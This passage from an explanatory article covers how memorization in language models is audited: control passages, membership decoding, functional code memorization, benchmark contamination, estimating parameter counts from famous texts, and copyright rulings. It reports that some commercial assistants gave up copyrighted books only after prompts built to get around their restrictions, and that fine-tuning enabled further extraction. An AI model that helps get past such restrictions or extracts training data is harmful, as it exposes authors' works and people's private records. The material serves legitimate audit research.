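With the top 20, she could still score a passage one token at a time by submitting the prefix, looking up the next true token, adding it to the text and repeating. The walking-guide audit would take about 60,000 requests for the suspected passages and the first set of controls alone. If a true token falls outside the top 20, its probability is unknown. She could count the whole passage as zero if she did the same for the controls, but the test would then miss many weakly memorized passages. The interface must also let the model continue plain text.

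If an interface returns only text, an auditor has to estimate probabilities by sampling. That works for a passage that appears once in a hundred attempts, but not for one with a probability of 10⁻¹². Such an audit can find very little beyond text that the model readily reproduces.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain that commercial products may also alter prompts or filter output, so a product can withhold text that its model has memorized. They cite a study by Ahmed and colleagues that extracted large parts of books from four commercial products. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after prompts designed to get around their restrictions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 needed no such prompts.

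The auditor must also know when the training data ends. If the developer later added newer text, the model may have trained on some of the auditor's control passages, and the test may miss passages the model memorized.

### Why post-training complicates the baseline

Post-training can raise a model's confidence without adding knowledge, so a threshold set on a base model doesn't apply to the assistant built from it. Running the controls through the assistant solves part of the problem, because a general rise in confidence affects them too. But if the assistant tends to discuss a passage instead of continuing it, a low probability for the true continuation is only weak evidence that the assistant hasn't memorized the passage.

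Fine-tuning can also make memorized text easier to extract. Lemley and Cooper cite work in which fine-tuning GPT-4 allowed researchers to extract additional text from its original training data. They also cite a study in which Xinyue Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on some books and could then extract other books that the models had seen earlier. An auditor who uses this method needs controls that go through the same fine-tuning, and should report that the extraction came from a modified model.

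A model labeled "base" may still have had some post-training. Lemley and Cooper note that Llama 3.1 70B did, although it is not a chatbot. The safest course is to test the version closest to the original pretraining, then test the assistant separately if the audit concerns what its users can obtain.

### When the right token ranks second

Audits that use greedy decoding miss passages in which the model ranks a few of the right tokens just below the top. Chen and Shokri measure these near misses by counting k, the number of tokens in an n-token suffix that are not the model's first choice. Greedy decoding exactly reproduces a suffix with k = 0.

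The paper illustrates the risk with an invented record, "Alice's ID is 123 456 789". Given everything up to "456", the model continues with "666", so an audit that uses greedy decoding would classify the number as safe. But if someone corrects just the next digit to "7", the model completes the number with "89".

Their extraction method, membership decoding, is designed to make such corrections automatically. At each step, it compares the target model's probabilities with those of a reference model, such as a smaller one from the same family, and favours tokens to which the target model gives an unexpectedly high probability. The true token was often among the top five or ten. The method recovered some 10-token suffixes in which greedy decoding would have got one or two tokens wrong.

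Chen and Shokri describe about 90% of training sequences as partially memorized, but a low k alone is not evidence of memorization. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, OLMo 2 32B correctly predicted 58% of next tokens in Wikipedia text that it had not seen. If its errors were independent, about 14% of unseen 10-token suffixes would have a k of 2 or less. Some of the sequences that Chen and Shokri count as partially memorized must therefore be partially predictable rather than memorized.

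Identity numbers are short, but good controls are easier to make for them than for other short texts. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model has memorized Ilse Varnhagen's number. She can generate 9,999 random numbers that follow the same rules for length, regional codes and check digits, and score each one after the same prefix. If only two of them score at least as high as the real number, the p-value is (1 + 2) ÷ 10,000, or 0.0003. The model would clearly contain some information about the number, even if it never produced it under greedy decoding. Repeating the test with other people's names in the prefix would show whether the model associates the number with Varnhagen in particular.

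### Code that does the same thing in different words

A model can also reproduce what a program does without reproducing its text. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (June 2026), Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues looked for functions (self-contained pieces of a program) that behaved like functions in the training data but were written differently. They were interested in rules that a company might want to protect, such as the logic of a trading or recommendation system.

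The study covered four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and code in five programming languages. Another language model selected functions with meaningful logic, up to 5,000 from each dataset. Each tested model was given a function's opening line and some of the preceding code, and wrote the rest of the function by greedy decoding. An AI coding agent then generated about ten test inputs, ran the original function and the model's version on each, and compared everything they did, including return values, errors and changes to files.

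A function counted as functionally memorized if it met three conditions:

- The new version behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Its text was not close to the original, with a score below 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences.
- A reference model, usually an earlier version from before the relevant stage of training, failed to produce an equivalent function.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the selected functions met all three criteria. The models reproduced 0.3% to 1.0% of them almost word for word when the reference model did not. In one example, the new function had a BLEU score of only 0.26 but matched the original's behaviour on 80% of inputs, while the reference model's version matched on none.

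An audit based on the probability of the original wording would probably miss most of these cases, because a model that restructures a function assigns low probability to the original's exact token sequence. Meeus and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge could replace some of the slow testing, identifying 68% of the functional matches at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The reference model is essential here because, on one collection of Python code, it reproduced 1.2% of functions almost word for word, compared with 1.6% for the tested model. But extra training on code may also make a model better at writing functions it has never seen, much as Banaei and colleagues found with scientific papers, and the comparison can't separate this from memorization. Running the same test on new functions would show how much of the 0.3% to 3.4% comes from general improvement. The comparison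 can also understate memorization, because some of the code was already in the reference model's training data. For that code, it captures only what the tested model gained from seeing it again.

### Has the model seen the exam?

Benchmark contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. An auditor can look for it by comparing the model's token probabilities on published questions with those on new questions of the same kind, which serve as controls. Shi and colleagues ran matched tests of OLMo 2 that come close to this design. The better methods in their tests separated GSM8K maths problems in the training data from unseen ones fairly well.

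That is evidence of exposure but not of an inflated score, since a model may have seen the wording of a problem it could have solved anyway. To measure the effect on the score, the auditor must also compare accuracy on exposed questions with accuracy on new questions of equal difficulty.

Studies without clean controls are much harder to interpret. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) define a model's "memorization advantage" as the difference between the probability of an answer after the original prompt and after a similar, unseen prompt. In their experiments, they instead made small changes to prompts from 19 benchmarks and recorded the largest drop in the quality of eight code models' answers.

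StarCoder, whose training data included the programming problems in APPS, was highly sensitive to prompt changes on that dataset, with scores of up to 0.8. This is consistent with contamination, but Djiré and colleagues accept that high sensitivity can also come from gaps in a model's knowledge. Low scores are ambiguous too. Sensitivity stayed below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security repairs, which they take as a sign that contamination is less of a problem than many researchers fear. However, a model that does badly on the original prompts would also score low, because its answers have little room to get worse.

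Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, removed one long word from each of 513 MMLU exam questions and asked six models to fill the gap. GPT-4o restored the exact word in 62.1% of cases. They treat the difference between this rate and the chance of drawing the right word at random from the vocabulary, about 0.002%, as a sign of memorization. But a competent reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the question, so the right baseline, which the study lacks, is the models' success on newly written questions with a word removed in the same way.

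Their other evidence is more modest. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when the questions described their subjects indirectly instead of naming them. The drop could reflect memorized wording, but the reworded questions may also have been harder.

### Estimating a model's size from famous books

Nikolić uses memorization to audit a model's parameter count when the developer keeps that number secret. He gives a model fragments of famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland* and checks how often it writes the correct next word. Larger models can memorize more, so they should be right more often.

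He also measures accuracy on obscure texts and subtracts it, which gives what he calls lifted accuracy:

lifted accuracy = accuracy on the famous text − average accuracy on obscure texts

For example, if a model gets 70% of the words right in *Alice* and 45% in obscure books, its lifted accuracy is 25 percentage points. The subtraction is meant to remove general skill at predicting English. But the baseline comes from only a few obscure texts and is uncertain, so Nikolić uses both the raw and the lifted figures. He uses a statistical method to combine hundreds of these measurements into one number per model, then fits a curve relating that number to the model's size.

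Across 19 open models of known size, the curve accounted for 95% of the variation. Nikolić then applied the method to 21 commercial models. The method gives lower bounds on their sizes and needs no token probabilities.

The method assumes that every large model had about the same exposure to famous texts, and that size matters more than any other difference in training. That is more plausible for *Alice* than for a modern novel like *The Alchemist*, which Llama 3.1 70B had memorized far more thoroughly than two models of similar size from other developers. A developer that removed duplicates carefully or trained with the goldfish loss could make a large model look small, which is another reason to treat the results as lower bounds.

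### Is a memorized book a copy?

Whether a model that has memorized a book contains a copy of it is a disputed legal question. US copyright law defines a copy as a material object that holds a work stably enough for someone to perceive, reproduce or communicate it. Lemley and Cooper argue that courts will probably apply this definition by asking how easily someone can extract the work. Both worked on the book extraction studies, and Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits they discuss.

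On their reading, Llama 3.1 70B probably does contain a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, because a short prompt and a fixed procedure produce nearly the whole book every time. As far as current methods can detect, it contains no copy of *Sandman Slim* in any meaningful legal sense. The hard cases fall between these two, when the model produces a passage only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts.

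Lemley and Cooper think the model probably contains no copy of such passages. If one attempt in 1,000 reproduces a page, the other 999 produce different text, and nobody would say that the model stores all of those outputs in advance. Microsoft Word can produce any novel too, but only if someone types it in. Lemley and Cooper see the weakness in this argument. The memorized page may have a probability of one in 1,000 while each alternative has one in 100 million, in which case the page clearly has a special status in the model.

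The test also depends on the extraction method. Beam search sometimes finds a passage on the first try that random sampling would produce once in 1,000. With a better search method, a model that contains no copy under the test could therefore be found to contain one, without any change to its parameters. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer will change as methods improve.

Others reject the idea that memorization creates a copy. Lemley and Cooper discuss a 2026 paper in which Adi Haviv, Niva Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that the law should distinguish memorization from copying, because nobody can read a book in a model's parameters and the text appears only after someone supplies a suitable prompt. Haviv and colleagues compare this to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where the image comes from the reconstruction. Lemley and Cooper reply that the model itself generates the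 text, without a separate system to rebuild it. The matched comparisons support them on this technical point, since Llama gives unseen books probabilities many orders of magnitude lower with the same kind of prompt, but they don't settle what the law should count as a copy.

The US Copyright Office takes a broader view than Lemley and Cooper. It holds that because the parameters are stored in a tangible medium, anything contained in them is a fixed copy. If courts applied this view to everything that a matched comparison identifies as memorized, even a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ might count as a copy.

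European courts have reached opposite conclusions. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, and found that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics. The case was under appeal when Lemley and Cooper wrote. The same month, in a case brought by Getty Images, an English court ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. The two courts considered different kinds of model and different evidence.

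The Munich court ruled for GEMA again in July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) reports that the case concerned hits such as "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young". The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found memorization in the model was itself a reproduction, separate from the songs users generated. The court reasoned that the model must hold a copy because people could get the originals out of it, and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some detail.

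When Lemley and Cooper wrote, no US court had decided whether a model contains a copy of the text it has memorized. If it does, the model may infringe copyright even if nobody ever generates the text, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model makes another copy. Developers could still argue that the use is fair, or that a copy nobody can practically reach is too trivial to count. Lemley and Cooper prefer a rule based on what a model outputs. Under that rule, proving memorization would not be enough, and an auditor would also have to show that users can obtain the text.
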